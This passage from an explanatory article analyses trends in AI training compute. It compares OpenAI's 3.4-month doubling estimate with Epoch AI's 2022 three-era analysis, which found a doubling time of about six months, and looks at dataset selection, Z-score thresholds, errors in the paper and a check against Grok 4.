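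By the end of 2021, the choice of starting point mattered less. To stay on even the lower trend line, a developer would have needed a training run with 100 times the compute of GPT-3's by August 2021, and more than 270 times by December. Nvidia had estimated that training a model with a trillion parameters, almost six times as many as GPT-3, would take 42,000 petaflop/s-days. Lohn and Musser noted that such a model, if released in October 2021, would have been a year behind the trend. They expected the growth to slow gradually rather than end abruptly.

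### Testing the trend against Grok 4

Later models make a much longer test possible. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 appeared 93 months after AlphaGo Zero, which is enough time for 27.4 doublings at 3.4 months each. AlphaGo Zero's 1,860 petaflop/s-days convert to 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, so the trend gives

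1.6 × 10^23 × 2^27.4 ≈ 3 × 10^31 FLOP.

That is about 55,000 times the estimate for Grok 4. A trend starting from AlphaGo Zero would have reached Grok 4's compute around the start of 2021. Lohn and Musser's lower trendline gives about 5 × 10^29 FLOP for July 2025, which is still about 900 times the Grok 4 estimate.

A larger run may already exist. Brockman said that GPT-6 Astra was the first model OpenAI trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest*. But if each of 100,000 GPUs performed 10^15 useful operations per second, they would need about 9,000 years to complete 3 × 10^31 operations. Even a run with 20 times Grok 4's training compute would fall short of the AlphaGo Zero trend by a factor of nearly 3,000.

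The projected and actual costs are just as far apart. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 cost $490 million and took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, or about $2 per chip-hour. If Lohn and Musser's trend had continued and prices had not fallen, the largest run in July 2025 would have cost between $2 trillion and $3 trillion. They calculated that a run in the summer of 2026 would cost as much as US GDP. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on all its compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Annualized, that is just over 0.1% of US GDP, and it covers much more than one training run.

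Carey, Lohn and Musser were therefore right that growth at this rate could not last, but it ended well before companies reached the limit of what they could afford. GPT-3 probably cost about $4.6 million, less than half of Carey's figure for AlphaGo Zero and a tiny fraction of the $20 billion that Carey thought a company could afford. Staying on Lohn and Musser's trendline at the end of 2021 would have cost about as much as xAI spent on Grok 4 three and a half years later. Spending limits explain why the trend had to end eventually, but not why it ended when it did. The difficulty of using more chips at once and AlphaGo Zero's unusual size for its time may both be part of the reason.

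### Growth did not stop

The compute of the largest training run rose about 3,100-fold from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, doubling every eight months on average. Nearly all of that growth came after GPT-3. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, compute rose about 1,600-fold in just over five years, doubling every 5.8 months, so the slow years before 2021 did not mark the end of rapid growth.

Growth since Grok 4 is harder to judge. Epoch AI found that the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-5 used less compute than that of GPT-4.5, although the total used to develop it, including experiments, was probably higher. According to backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic has said that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of Grok 4's total. A commenter pointed out that the largest Claude models could still have used more.

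Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* argues that growth in the compute used for the initial training stage has paused rather than ended. Companies had found more efficient ways to turn compute into better performance, and they needed time to build larger data centers. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a training run of 10^27 FLOP, only twice the compute used for Grok 4, would require at least 200,000 GPUs.

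Carey's method gives a much later limit if compute doubles more slowly. In 2022 Epoch AI repeated the calculation with a doubling time of six months, or 0.6 orders of magnitude per year. If the price of computation falls tenfold every 12 years, the cost grows by about 0.52 orders of magnitude per year, and Carey's 20,000-fold increase in spending takes a little over eight years. Epoch AI considered three scenarios, in which the growth lasted about 8, 12 or 18 more years depending on how quickly chips improved, and gave the shortest a weight of 75%.

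From these scenarios, Epoch AI projected that training the largest model in 2025 would take about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of roughly 2 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. Grok 4 took about six times the central figure. A forecast based on six-month doubling was therefore too low for 2025, but far closer than one based on OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time.

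## The 2022 dataset and its division into three eras

The dataset behind the six-month doubling time began as a collection of parameter counts. In June 2021 Jaime Sevilla, Pablo Villalobos and Juan Felipe Cerón published *Parameter Counts in Machine Learning*, now on Epoch AI's website, with the sizes of 139 systems developed since 1952. They chose parameters because papers usually state the number or give enough detail to calculate it. They acknowledged that the measure was rough. For example, a mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters on each example, so it can have a huge number of them and still need relatively little compute. They thought training compute was arguably more important and planned to add it. They offered $5 for each correction or new entry, up to $600 in all, and Sevilla invited volunteers to help extend the list.

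They estimated by eye that model size doubled every 18 to 24 months from 2000 until some time between 2016 and 2018, when language models began to grow much faster. They saw no break in this trend around 2011 or 2012, when deep learning took off, but considered the evidence weak. Training compute does show a break at about that time. Compute depends on both model size and the amount of training, so the two findings are compatible if developers in the early 2010s mainly trained for longer or on more data, or used designs such as image networks that apply each parameter many times.

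### From parameter counts to Epoch AI

Lennart Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* (2021) made the first estimate from the new compute figures. It used 57 models, including all of those in OpenAI's analysis. According to Heim's summary, 45 of the 57 dated from 2012 or later. Training compute doubled every 18.0 months before 2012 and every 6.2 months from 2012 to mid-2021. A single trend line through all the models since 1957 gave a doubling time of 11.5 months, which matches neither period.

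Heim declined to interpret these results because the dataset was incomplete, most of the compute figures were estimates, and the rule for choosing models was vague. It was also unclear which models a trend should be based on, since some researchers were deliberately building small, efficient models for phones and other devices. Heim thought an analysis of compute trends could not simply ignore these models.

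Sevilla, Heim and Villalobos then expanded the dataset with Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and Marius Hobbhahn. The six, who worked at five universities and one research center, published *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* in February 2022. Epoch AI was founded that April, according to its *2022 impact report*, and *Announcing Epoch* (Sevilla, Villalobos and colleagues, 2022) introduced it to the public in June under the name Epoch. Epoch AI lists its founders as the paper's six authors and Edu Roldán, a software engineer.

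Epoch AI has kept adding to the dataset ever since. Epoch AI's *Records* lists 3,731 models, 1,429 of them with a training compute figure.

### Which models qualified

The 2022 dataset contains 123 models. The earliest is Theseus, a maze-solving robot that Claude Shannon built in 1952, according to InfoQ (2022). Sevilla and colleagues found candidates in literature reviews, histories of the field, earlier datasets, lists of highly cited conference papers and suggestions from other people.

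To qualify, a system had to learn, its developers had to report experimental results, and it had to advance the state of the art. It also had to meet at least one test of notability:

- more than 1,000 citations
- historical importance
- an important improvement on the best previous result
- use in a notable setting, such as a major product

When several papers described the same system, the team kept only the most influential one.

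Citations take years to accumulate, so the team used its own judgment to choose models from 2020 onward. This made the selection most subjective at the end of the series, where an unusual model affects the fitted line most.

The inclusion rules have changed since 2022. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* sets the citation threshold at 5,000 and lets a model qualify on cost alone if training it cost more than $1 million and at least 1% as much as training the most expensive model to date. Because the cost rule selects directly for high compute, growth rates for "notable models" in recent versions of the database are not strictly comparable with those from 2022.

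### Estimating the compute

Like OpenAI, the team counted operations where possible and otherwise estimated compute from the chips used and the training time. The figures cover only the final training run, including both stages if developers first trained a model on a large general dataset and then adjusted it on a smaller one.

Epoch AI gives OpenAI's Image GPT, a network that generates pictures, as an example of the hardware method. OpenAI reported that the large version took about 2,500 days of training on one V100 chip, or the equivalent on many. The chip's peak speed is 125 × 10^12 operations per second, and the team assumed 30% utilisation:

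0.30 × 125 × 10^12 × 2,500 × 86,400 ≈ 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

OpenAI had not said whether it used 16-bit or 32-bit numbers. The team assumed 16-bit, since a company training a large model has good reason to use the faster format. This assumption has a large effect on the result, because 16-bit speed was about seven times 32-bit speed on the chips researchers typically used in 2020.

Many papers did not name the chip, so Sevilla and colleagues used the average speed of the chips in other papers from the same year. They also write that they often assumed a utilisation of 10%, although their guide recommends 30% for large language models and 40% for other networks. If a model's chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, the 10% assumption would make the estimate four times too low.

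The team nevertheless expected most estimates to be right within a factor of two. When they applied both methods to a few models, the results never differed by more than a factor of 1.7. But this test is only possible for well-documented models, so it provides little evidence about models whose hardware the team had to guess. Epoch AI's current labels are more cautious, and the best grade means accuracy within a factor of three.

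The team also used the expected accuracy to set the range of the random factors in the 1,000 bootstrap samples, from one half to two. It drew the factors evenly on a logarithmic scale, so halving an estimate was as likely as doubling it. This accounts for independent errors in the estimates for individual models, but not for an error that affects a whole period, such as assuming too low a utilisation for older papers.

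### Sorting models by Z-score

The team used Z-scores to decide which models were unusually small or large for their time. A Z-score is the distance of a value from the average, measured in standard deviations (a standard measure of how widely values are spread). For each model, the team took the logarithm of its compute and compared it with those of models published at around the same time:

Z = (log10(compute) − average of nearby models) / standard deviation of nearby models

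As an invented example, suppose the average for nearby models corresponds to 10^19 FLOP and the standard deviation is 1.2 orders of magnitude. A model with a Z-score of −2 would lie 2.4 orders of magnitude below the average, at about 4 × 10^16 FLOP. One with a Z-score of 0.76 would lie 0.91 orders of magnitude above it, at about 8 × 10^19 FLOP.

Sevilla and colleagues dropped five of the 123 models because their Z-scores were below −2. These were often from unusual areas such as poker, hide-and-seek and the cooperative card game Hanabi. They kept the unusually large models to study the systems that pushed compute upward. They classified models from late 2015 on as large-scale if their Z-score was at least 0.76 and as regular-scale otherwise.

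The thresholds are less objective than they look, because the team first marked the outliers by eye on the chart and then chose thresholds that would select them automatically. In a normal distribution, about 22% of models would exceed the 0.76 threshold, so the threshold alone cannot show that the models above it are a separate group. The description of the method is also slightly inconsistent. "Nearby" means within 1.5 years in one place and within two years in another, and one chart marks seven low outliers instead of five.

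Epoch AI now uses "large-scale" for any model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, a threshold that many of the large-scale models in the 2022 dataset do not meet.

### The three trends

The team fitted a separate line to each of three groups of models.

| Trend | Models fitted | Number of models | Doubling time | Growth over ten years at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre Deep Learning, 1952 to 2010 | All | 19 | 21.3 months | about 50-fold |
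| Deep Learning, 2010 to 2022 | Regular-scale | 72 | 5.7 months | about 2 million-fold |
| Large-Scale, September 2015 to 2022 | Large-scale | 16 | 9.9 months | about 4,500-fold |

The slow trend is based on only one model for every three years, but the long period it covers makes up for that. As a check, the team fitted a line to the ten pre-2010 models that set compute records. That fit gave a similar doubling time of 19.9 months, with a 95% interval of 14.4 to 30.4. Even the lower end is more than twice the doubling time for regular-scale models after 2010.

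The regular-scale trend has the most data. When the team started the fit with AlexNet in September 2012, the doubling time was still 5.7 months, with an interval of 5.0 to 6.8. The line accounted for 69% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. Much of the rest comes from the wide spread between models published at the same time, so the doubling time describes the average but predicts any single model's compute poorly. The large-scale trend is the least certain of the three, with an interval of 7.7 to 17.1 months.

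The second era replaced the first around 2010, but the Large-Scale Era, which began in late 2015, overlaps with the second. The training compute of regular-scale models continued to double about every 5.7 months, while large-scale models formed a separate, higher trend line. That line rises more slowly, but this does not mean that compute growth in general had slowed.

The lower line is steeper, so the gap between the two fitted lines shrinks. At the start of the Large-Scale Era, the upper line was at 4 × 10^21 FLOP and the lower at 3 × 10^18, a gap of about 1,300-fold. By early 2022 they were at 6 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a 30-fold gap. If both trends had continued, the lines would have met around 2027. The largest models cannot fall below the ordinary ones, so the two trends could have held only for a limited period.

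The paper puts the gap at 10- to 100-fold in its abstract, about 100-fold in its results, and 100- to 1,000-fold in its conclusion. The shrinking gap also helps explain these differences, since each figure is roughly right for part of the period.

Some other figures in the paper are also inconsistent. The doubling time before 2010 is about 20 months in the abstract, 18 in the conclusion and 21.3 in the tables. The tables are the better source because they show the fits themselves. The 18-month figure matches Heim's earlier estimate and may be left over from it. The three groups in the table above add up to 107 models, although 118 remained after the team removed the outliers. Other tables in the paper count 77 regular-scale models and 19 or 20 large-scale ones. These differences have little effect on the growth rates. With 20 large-scale models, for example, the doubling time is 10.3 months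 instead of 9.9.

The published figures for total growth differ much more. Sevilla and colleagues say in a summary of the paper that training compute had grown by a factor of 10 billion since 2010. Heim's later summary of the same work gives a factor of 55 million over 12 years. Heim's figure fits the reported trend, since it implies a doubling every 5.6 months. A 10-billion-fold increase over the same period would need a doubling every 4.3 months. The larger figure may come from comparing the largest models of 2022 with ordinary ones from 2010.

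### Why the authors saw a separate trend

The main argument for a separate large-scale trend is that, from about 2016, companies were willing to spend far more on a few projects than earlier models would have led anyone to expect. Sevilla and colleagues suggest that these were flagship projects whose aims could justify exceptional budgets. AlphaGo Zero and AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, attracted much publicity, and OpenAI could sell access to GPT-3.

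The team cites rough cost estimates of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero in 2017 (at public rental prices), $12 million for AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3 in 2020. These estimates support the idea that spending jumped around 2016 or 2017, but they do not show that spending per model kept rising.

Heim's later summary reports that every model since 2015 that set a record for training compute came from industry, while the share of notable models from universities had fallen. Over the 12 years in which training compute grew about 50 million-fold, the performance of the best supercomputer grew only about 245-fold. Better machines could not have produced most of the growth, so developers must have spent much more on each model.

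The training compute of record-setting models also jumped around September 2015, when the first version of AlphaGo appeared. "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" adds that a separate trend explains what happened after 2017 better than a single trend does. However, the paper cautions against using record-setters to estimate growth rates, because a few exceptionally expensive projects can dominate the records.

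"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" described the three eras as one of its "more speculative contributions" and acknowledged that the large-scale trend might be noise. The researchers could not tell whether AlphaGo and its successors were a new kind of project or the next step in an existing trend, because they did not know what the companies expected to gain.

They also listed 13 models that could reasonably fall on either side of the threshold, almost as many as there are in the large-scale fit. These included Google's Neural Architecture Search, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, the poker program Libratus, and OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. The team found that moving the threshold changed the growth rates only a little, but having so many models near it is hard to reconcile with two clearly separate groups.

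### Growth by domain

The team also fitted separate lines by field for the years from 2009 to 2022, with regular-scale and large-scale models together.

| Domain | Number of models | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 25 | 6.0 months | 5.1 to 7.4 months |
| Language | 36 | 4.8 months | 4.1 to 6.2 months |
| Games | 13 | 4.5 months | No clear trend |
| Other | 19 | 6.8 months | 5.8 to 8.2 months |

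"Other" covers speech, robotics, driving, recommender systems and several more fields, each with fewer than ten models. Training compute grew at a similar rate in vision, language, this mixed group and the whole dataset, so the six-month doubling does not come from one unusually fast field.

Training compute appears to have grown fastest for language models, but the interval for their growth rate overlaps with the one for vision models. The faster rate may also partly reflect the mix of models, since many of the largest late models, such as GPT-3, were language models and raise the end of their trend line.

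The figure for games means very little because the interval for the slope runs from 0.0 to 1.1 orders of magnitude per year, or from no growth to more than tenfold growth each year. In some bootstrap samples compute fell over time, which gives a negative doubling time. The games group combines huge corporate projects such as AlphaGo Zero with much smaller research systems. The paper gives three possible reasons for the lack of a trend: too few models, real differences in how much compute each game requires, and less sustained effort to scale up game-playing systems.

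### Biases in the sample

The dataset favors systems described in academic papers, because companies often publish little about their commercial systems. It also favors papers in English, but "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" treats this as a smaller problem, since researchers publish most notable work in English.

Selecting models by notability is a more serious problem. The 2022 paper suggests that its choices favored large, recent models, and that this would make its doubling times too long because the largest models had grown more slowly than the others. But the bias could also make the doubling times too short. If recent models were included partly for their size and older ones for their citations, the recent end of the trend line would be too high.

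A larger dataset would contain more obscure papers, which tend to report experiments that used less compute. Adding such papers evenly across the decades would lower the trend line without changing its slope, but minor papers from the 1960s are much harder to find than recent ones. "Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" therefore predicted that a larger sample would slightly lengthen the doubling time before 2010 and shorten it in recent years. The imbalance remained in June 2026, when Epoch AI's database held 215 models from before 2010 and more than 3,300 from later years. Epoch AI described its coverage of the early period as "quite sparse".

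The estimates may also contain calculation mistakes. The team published its reasoning with each estimate and received few corrections, which is mildly reassuring, although it may also mean that few people checked.

"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" could not measure how many large models companies had kept secret. Corporate laboratories built most of the highest-compute systems and did not have to publish them. If those laboratories became more secretive toward 2022, the trend line for large-scale models would be too low at its end, and the true doubling time would be shorter than 9.9 months.

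## Why one analysis found 3.4 months and the other about six

The two estimates differ mainly because they cover different years. OpenAI's newest result dates from December 2017, while the 2022 dataset runs to February 2022. When Sevilla and colleagues fitted a line only to their models from OpenAI's period, they found a doubling every 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's 3.4.

"Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning" lists three differences from OpenAI's analysis: it includes more models, covers a longer period, and separates large-scale models from the rest. It says either the longer period or the separation is enough to explain the gap. Its figures support this for the period, but only partly for the separation. The list leaves out the rule for choosing models, which may matter more than the paper's comparison suggests.

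### Estimation methods

Both teams used the same two methods to estimate compute, and Epoch AI says its guide to those methods is largely based on OpenAI's post. Both also used log-linear fits.

The two analyses even seem to have treated one of the hardest cases, Neural Architecture Search, the same way. That system trained 12,800 trial networks, and Epoch AI's guide advises against counting the trial versions that researchers train while looking for a final design. But Sevilla and colleagues list it among the systems that could reasonably count as large-scale, and a single trial network used far too little compute to qualify, so they must have counted the whole search, as OpenAI did.

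Different assumptions about utilisation can explain only a small part of the gap. OpenAI usually assumed that GPUs ran at 33% of their peak speed, while Sevilla and colleagues often assumed 10%, which makes an estimate less than a third as large. Even if this lowered only the newest estimates in OpenAI's 63-month period, the doubling time would lengthen from 3.4 months to only about 3.8. For it to reach 5.7 months, the ratio between the two sets of estimates would have to change by a factor of about 180 over that period.

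### Sample size

Sevilla and colleagues say in their summary of the paper that they had about ten times as much data as OpenAI, but the advantage was smaller over comparable years. After removing outliers, they had 93 models from AlexNet onward, about six times OpenAI's 15, and only 31 from the period OpenAI studied. A larger sample makes the estimated growth rate more certain, but does not by itself make it slower.

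Even with 31 models, the 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 2.8 to 6.2 months, which includes both 3.4 and 5.7. Anyone who had only these models in 2018 could not have ruled out a six-month doubling time.

The agreement between the datasets is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they share many models. In 2021, Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* found a doubling time of 3.6 months for OpenAI's period. Of Heim's 57 models, 12 dated from before 2012 and 28 came out after AlphaZero, so 17 fell within the period, including all 15 of OpenAI's results. If the 2022 dataset also kept those results, they make up nearly half of its 31 models.

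### The same dataset over different periods

Sevilla and colleagues split their data at the release of AlphaZero and fitted separate lines before and after it. The fourth column gives the compute at the start and end of each fitted line, and the slopes are in orders of magnitude per year.

| Period | Models | Number | Fitted line (FLOP) | Slope | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
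| Sept 2012 to Dec 2017 | All | 31 | 1 × 10^16 to 1 × 10^21 | 1.0 | 3.7 months | 2.8 to 6.2 |
| Sept 2012 to Dec 2017 | Regular-scale | 24 | 2 × 10^16 to 1 × 10^20 | 0.8 | 4.5 months | 3.2 to 7.8 |
| Sept 2015 to Dec 2017 | Large-scale | 7 | 6 × 10^20 to 3 × 10^23 | 1.2 | 3.0 months | 2.1 to 3.5 |
| Dec 2017 to Feb 2022 | All | 62 | 5 × 10^19 to 1 × 10^23 | 0.8 | 4.5 months | 3.3 to 7.1 |
| Dec 2017 to Feb 2022 | Regular-scale | 47 | 2 × 10^19 to 3 × 10^22 | 0.9 | 4.2 months | 3.1 to 6.0 |
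| Dec 2017 to Feb 2022 | Large-scale | 15 | 1 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 | 0.4 | 8.7 months | 5.4 to 14.6 |
| Sept 2012 to Feb 2022 | All | 93 | 8 × 10^16 to 7 × 10^22 | 0.6 | 5.7 months | 4.9 to 6.8 |
| Sept 2012 to Feb 2022 | Regular-scale | 72 | 4 × 10^16 to 2 × 10^22 | 0.6 | 5.7 months | 5.0 to 6.8 |
| Sept 2015 to Feb 2022 | Large-scale | 19 | 4 × 10^21 to 6 × 10^23 | 0.3 | 10.7 months | 7.8 to 27.2 |

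Two entries differ from the published table. The paper gives 2 × 10^17 FLOP as the starting value of the trend line for the seven early large-scale models, but the line has that value only when extended back to September 2012. At the stated slope, the line would be at about 6 × 10^20 FLOP in September 2015, when those models begin. The paper also gives the last row's start date as December 2017, although the row's figures match those it gives elsewhere for 2016 to 2022.

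The text contains a third error, which is that OpenAI's period ended with "AlphaZero in December 2018". The table beside it gives the correct date, December 2017. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), the AlphaZero preprint, appeared on 5 December 2017, and OpenAI could hardly have included a result from December 2018 in a post from May of that year. The wrong date probably comes from a later DeepMind article, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), published on 6 December 2018. Heim's 2021 post contains the same mistake. The error does not affect the fits.

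Moving the end of the period from December 2017 to February 2022 lengthens the doubling time for all models from 3.7 to 5.7 months. This 2.0-month increase makes up most of the 2.3-month gap between the two published figures. Heim's smaller dataset shows the same pattern, with compute doubling every 3.6 months in OpenAI's period and every 6.2 months from 2012 to mid-2021.

Sevilla and colleagues say in their summary that analyses based on OpenAI's result were "biased towards rapid developments" by a factor of about two. This criticism is fair for forecasts that extended the 3.4-month trend beyond 2017. But for the years OpenAI studied, Sevilla and colleagues' own best estimate of the doubling time is only about 10% longer than OpenAI's.

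### Why the whole period looks slower than either part

Across all models, compute doubled every 3.7 months before December 2017 and every 4.5 months after it, yet every 5.7 months over the whole period. These rates look contradictory because one would expect the overall rate to lie between the other two.

A single line through the whole period rises more slowly than either of the two shorter lines because the shorter lines do not meet. The earlier line ends at 10^21 FLOP in December 2017, and the later one starts that same month at 5 × 10^19, twenty times lower. That drop offsets part of the growth along the two lines.

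The earlier line rises by 5 orders of magnitude in 5.25 years, and the later one by 3.3 in about 4.2 years. Together that makes 8.3 orders of magnitude in 9.4 years, or 0.9 per year, which would be a doubling every 4.1 months. But the twentyfold drop takes away 1.3 orders of magnitude:

(5 − 1.3 + 3.3) / 9.4 ≈ 0.74 orders of magnitude per year

This gives a doubling every 4.9 months, which is still faster than the fitted 5.7. The rest of the difference comes from how least squares works. The line through all 93 models does not have to pass through the ends of the shorter lines. It depends mostly on how models after December 2017 compare, on average, with those before. The middle of the earlier line lies at about 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP in spring 2015, and the middle of the later one at about 2.2 × 10^21 in January 2020, 4.7 years later:

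log10(2.2 × 10^21 / 3.2 × 10^18) / 4.7 ≈ 0.6 orders of magnitude per year

That is a doubling every six months. If the models were evenly spaced within each period, this comparison would have about three quarters of the weight in the overall slope, and the slopes within the two periods would have the rest.

The drop comes from the mix of models in the dataset, not from developers suddenly training smaller models at the end of 2017. Large-scale models make up almost the same share of both periods, 7 of 31 and 15 of 62, but their timing differs. All seven early ones date from the last 27 months of a 63-month period, and they include the exceptionally large AlphaGo systems of 2017, so they raise the end of the trend line and make it steeper. The later large-scale models are more spread out, and the first of them used much less compute than AlphaGo Zero.

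The dataset also has more models per year after AlphaZero (about 15) than before it (about 6). The larger yearly sample probably includes more models with modest compute, which would lower the later trend line.

Chance may play a part too, because the end of a fitted line is its least certain point. With evenly spaced models, the standard error there (the typical size of a chance error) is about

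2 × scatter / √(number of models),

where the scatter is the typical distance of a model from the line. From the share of the variation that each line explains, the scatter works out at about 1.5 orders of magnitude before December 2017 and 1.3 after it. The gap between the two lines then has a standard error of about 0.6 orders of magnitude. The twentyfold drop, at 1.3, is about twice that, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone, though not extremely so.

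### One trend that slowed, or two trends

Sevilla and colleagues interpret their table in two ways. In the first, a single trend slowed after 2017, from doubling every 3.7 months to every 4.5. If so, their doubling time is longer than OpenAI's because their data include the slower years as well as the fast ones.

On the other reading, large-scale models split off from the main trend in late 2015, while the training compute of regular-scale models kept growing at much the same rate, doubling every 4.5 months before December 2017 and every 4.2 months afterward. On this reading, OpenAI found faster growth because it fitted one line to both groups, and a line through early regular-scale models and later large-scale ones is steeper than the trend among regular-scale models alone.

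The team prefers two trends because a separate large-scale trend seemed to fit events after 2017 better. Lyzhov's *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* had shown that the old trend did not continue. The team also thought a sharp change in funding explained the large-scale models, though its cost estimates support only a jump around 2016 and 2017.

Lyzhov's evidence is less decisive than the team suggests. It shows that the largest training runs stopped doubling every 3.4 months, but that could also happen if a single trend slowed after 2017. The large-scale trend doesn't fit these runs especially well either. At a doubling every 8.7 months, the largest run would have grown about 12-fold in the 31 months between AlphaGo Zero and GPT-3, but it grew less than twofold. The trend line comes within about a factor of three of GPT-3, but AlphaGo Zero is far above it, and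 the team included GPT-3 in the data they fitted it to.

The table gives only weak support for a slowdown across all models. The doubling-time intervals are 2.8 to 6.2 months before December 2017 and 3.3 to 7.1 months after, which overlap so much that the growth rate could have stayed the same or even increased. A slowdown also would not explain the twentyfold drop. If the trend had only slowed, the line would have continued upward from 10^21 FLOP. At a doubling every 4.5 months, it would have passed 2 × 10^24 by February 2022, but the fitted line ends at 10^23.

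Separating the large-scale models cuts the drop from twentyfold to about fivefold, which is only slightly more than its standard error and could easily be due to chance. The doubling times for regular-scale models, 4.5 and 4.2 months, are also very close, although with intervals this wide that may be luck. But regular-scale models still show the same odd pattern as the whole dataset, with an overall doubling time of 5.7 months, longer than in either part.

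Separating out the large-scale models is also not necessary to get a figure of about six months. Over the whole period, the doubling time is 5.7 months with or without them. Within OpenAI's period, removing them lengthens the doubling time from 3.7 months to 4.5, which changes the slope only about half as much as extending the period to 2022 does. The claim that the separation is enough by itself therefore depends on the wide interval for regular-scale models, 3.2 to 7.8 months, which includes 5.7 but also 3.4.

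The large-scale models show the clearest change in the table. Their training compute doubled every 3.0 months up to December 2017 and every 8.7 months after it, and the two intervals do not overlap. Their fitted line also drops about thirtyfold between the periods. These changes are hard to reconcile with a single steady large-scale trend from 2015, but the early line is fitted to only seven models, several of them from the AlphaGo project.

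The choice of reading greatly affects forecasts. Over five years, a doubling every 4.5 months would multiply compute by about 10,000, while the large-scale rate of one doubling every 8.7 months would multiply it by about 120.

### Compute-heavy results and notable models

OpenAI chose well-known results that had "used a lot of compute for their time", while the 2022 team chose models for their importance. The Transformer, for example, easily qualifies as a notable model, but OpenAI left it off the trend chart because it needed so little compute. Near the end of OpenAI's period, low-compute models like this pull the trend line down in the 2022 dataset but are absent from OpenAI's.

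A reader of Heim's *Transformative AI and Compute* suggested that OpenAI's rule alone would tend to select models that showed faster growth. Heim had wondered the same thing but found OpenAI's criteria too vague to apply to the new data. In the same exchange, Heim said that including the one or two deliberately efficient models the analysis had left out would lengthen the doubling time since 2012 from 6.2 months to about 7.

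Choosing compute-heavy models makes growth look faster only if the chosen models move further above the average over time. If every chosen model used ten times the average for its year, the trend line would be higher but no steeper. The gap can widen simply because more models are produced each year. Suppose compute varies between models with a standard deviation of 1.2 orders of magnitude. The largest of 6 models in a year will typically be about 1.5 orders of magnitude above the average, and the largest of 15 about 2.1. Going from 6 models a year to 15 would therefore raise the yearly maximum nearly fourfold relative to the average, even if no developer became more ambitious.

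Later data show that selection can have a large effect. In 2024, Epoch AI fitted lines to two groups of models from the same database, both covering 2010 to June 2020. Training compute grew 3.2-fold a year for notable models and 6.9-fold a year for frontier models, those among the ten largest when they came out. These rates correspond to doubling times of 7.2 and 4.3 months, and their 90% intervals do not overlap. The longer doubling time is about 1.7 times the shorter, and 5.7 months is also about 1.7 times OpenAI's 3.4.

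The measured growth rate also depends on which models count as large. For 2010 to May 2024, Epoch AI found that training compute for frontier models grew by a factor of 5.3 a year, which means it doubled every 5.0 months. With the 2022 paper's Z-score rule, the same data gave a factor of 3.7 a year, or a doubling every 6.4 months.

These results make it harder to treat the choice of models as a minor factor. The close match between 3.4 and 3.7 months is limited evidence that the choice made little difference in OpenAI's period, because the two samples probably overlapped heavily and the 2022 dataset was small for those years. It had 98 models from 2010 to early 2022, while Epoch AI's 2024 analysis used 333 notable models from 2010 to May 2024. A fuller sample of notable models from 2012 to 2017 might have shown a doubling time longer than 3.7 months. In that case, the choice of models would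 explain more of the gap between the two analyses, and the difference in period would explain less.

OpenAI's figure measures how fast the largest training runs were growing, which matters for forecasting the most capable systems and their cost. The 5.7-month figure describes notable models as a group, so it is a better guide to how much compute researchers typically need for influential work. Sevilla and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the most compute-intensive models arguably deserve the most attention, since they are the most likely to advance the frontier.

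## Whether the faster growth began in 2010 or 2012

OpenAI dates the start of the faster growth to 2012, while Sevilla and colleagues tentatively prefer 2010. They write that it is not clear when the Deep Learning Era began, and in their summary they place its start "somewhere between 2010 and 2012".

Whether the faster growth began in 2010 or 2012 makes little difference to the growth rate, but it affects the explanation for the growth. Hernandez credited AlexNet's success in 2012 with starting the growth in investment. If compute was already growing quickly in 2010, something else must have started it.

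### The case for 2012

From 2010 to 2017, research teams competed each year to classify images from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million pictures. The organisers' account, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), calls 2012 "a turning point for large-scale object recognition". AlexNet, a deep network with 60 million parameters, competed that year. A year later, the vast majority of entries used the same general kind of network.

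OpenAI's reason for choosing 2012 is mainly that few researchers used GPUs before then.

But the 2012 date also reflects how OpenAI assembled its data. OpenAI joined its original results, which began with AlexNet, to the older ones in the addendum, and did not report trying any other break date. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (Dotan and Milli, 2019) reproduced the chart and concluded that the use of compute changed drastically in the same year that deep learning took off. The chart is weak evidence that the two happened together, because the break falls where OpenAI joined the two sets of results.

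### The case for 2010

Sevilla and colleagues argue in an appendix that AlexNet had more precedents than is commonly thought. AlexNet was large, ran on GPUs and beat traditional methods, but earlier systems had some or all of these features.

Researchers trained a small neural network on a GPU in 2005 and a convolutional network, the same type as AlexNet, in 2006. The speedup was modest at first, about threefold for the 2005 network. GPUs were also awkward to program. Until 2007, according to *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2010), programmers had to express the whole calculation as graphics operations. Nvidia then released CUDA, a general-purpose programming language for its GPUs.

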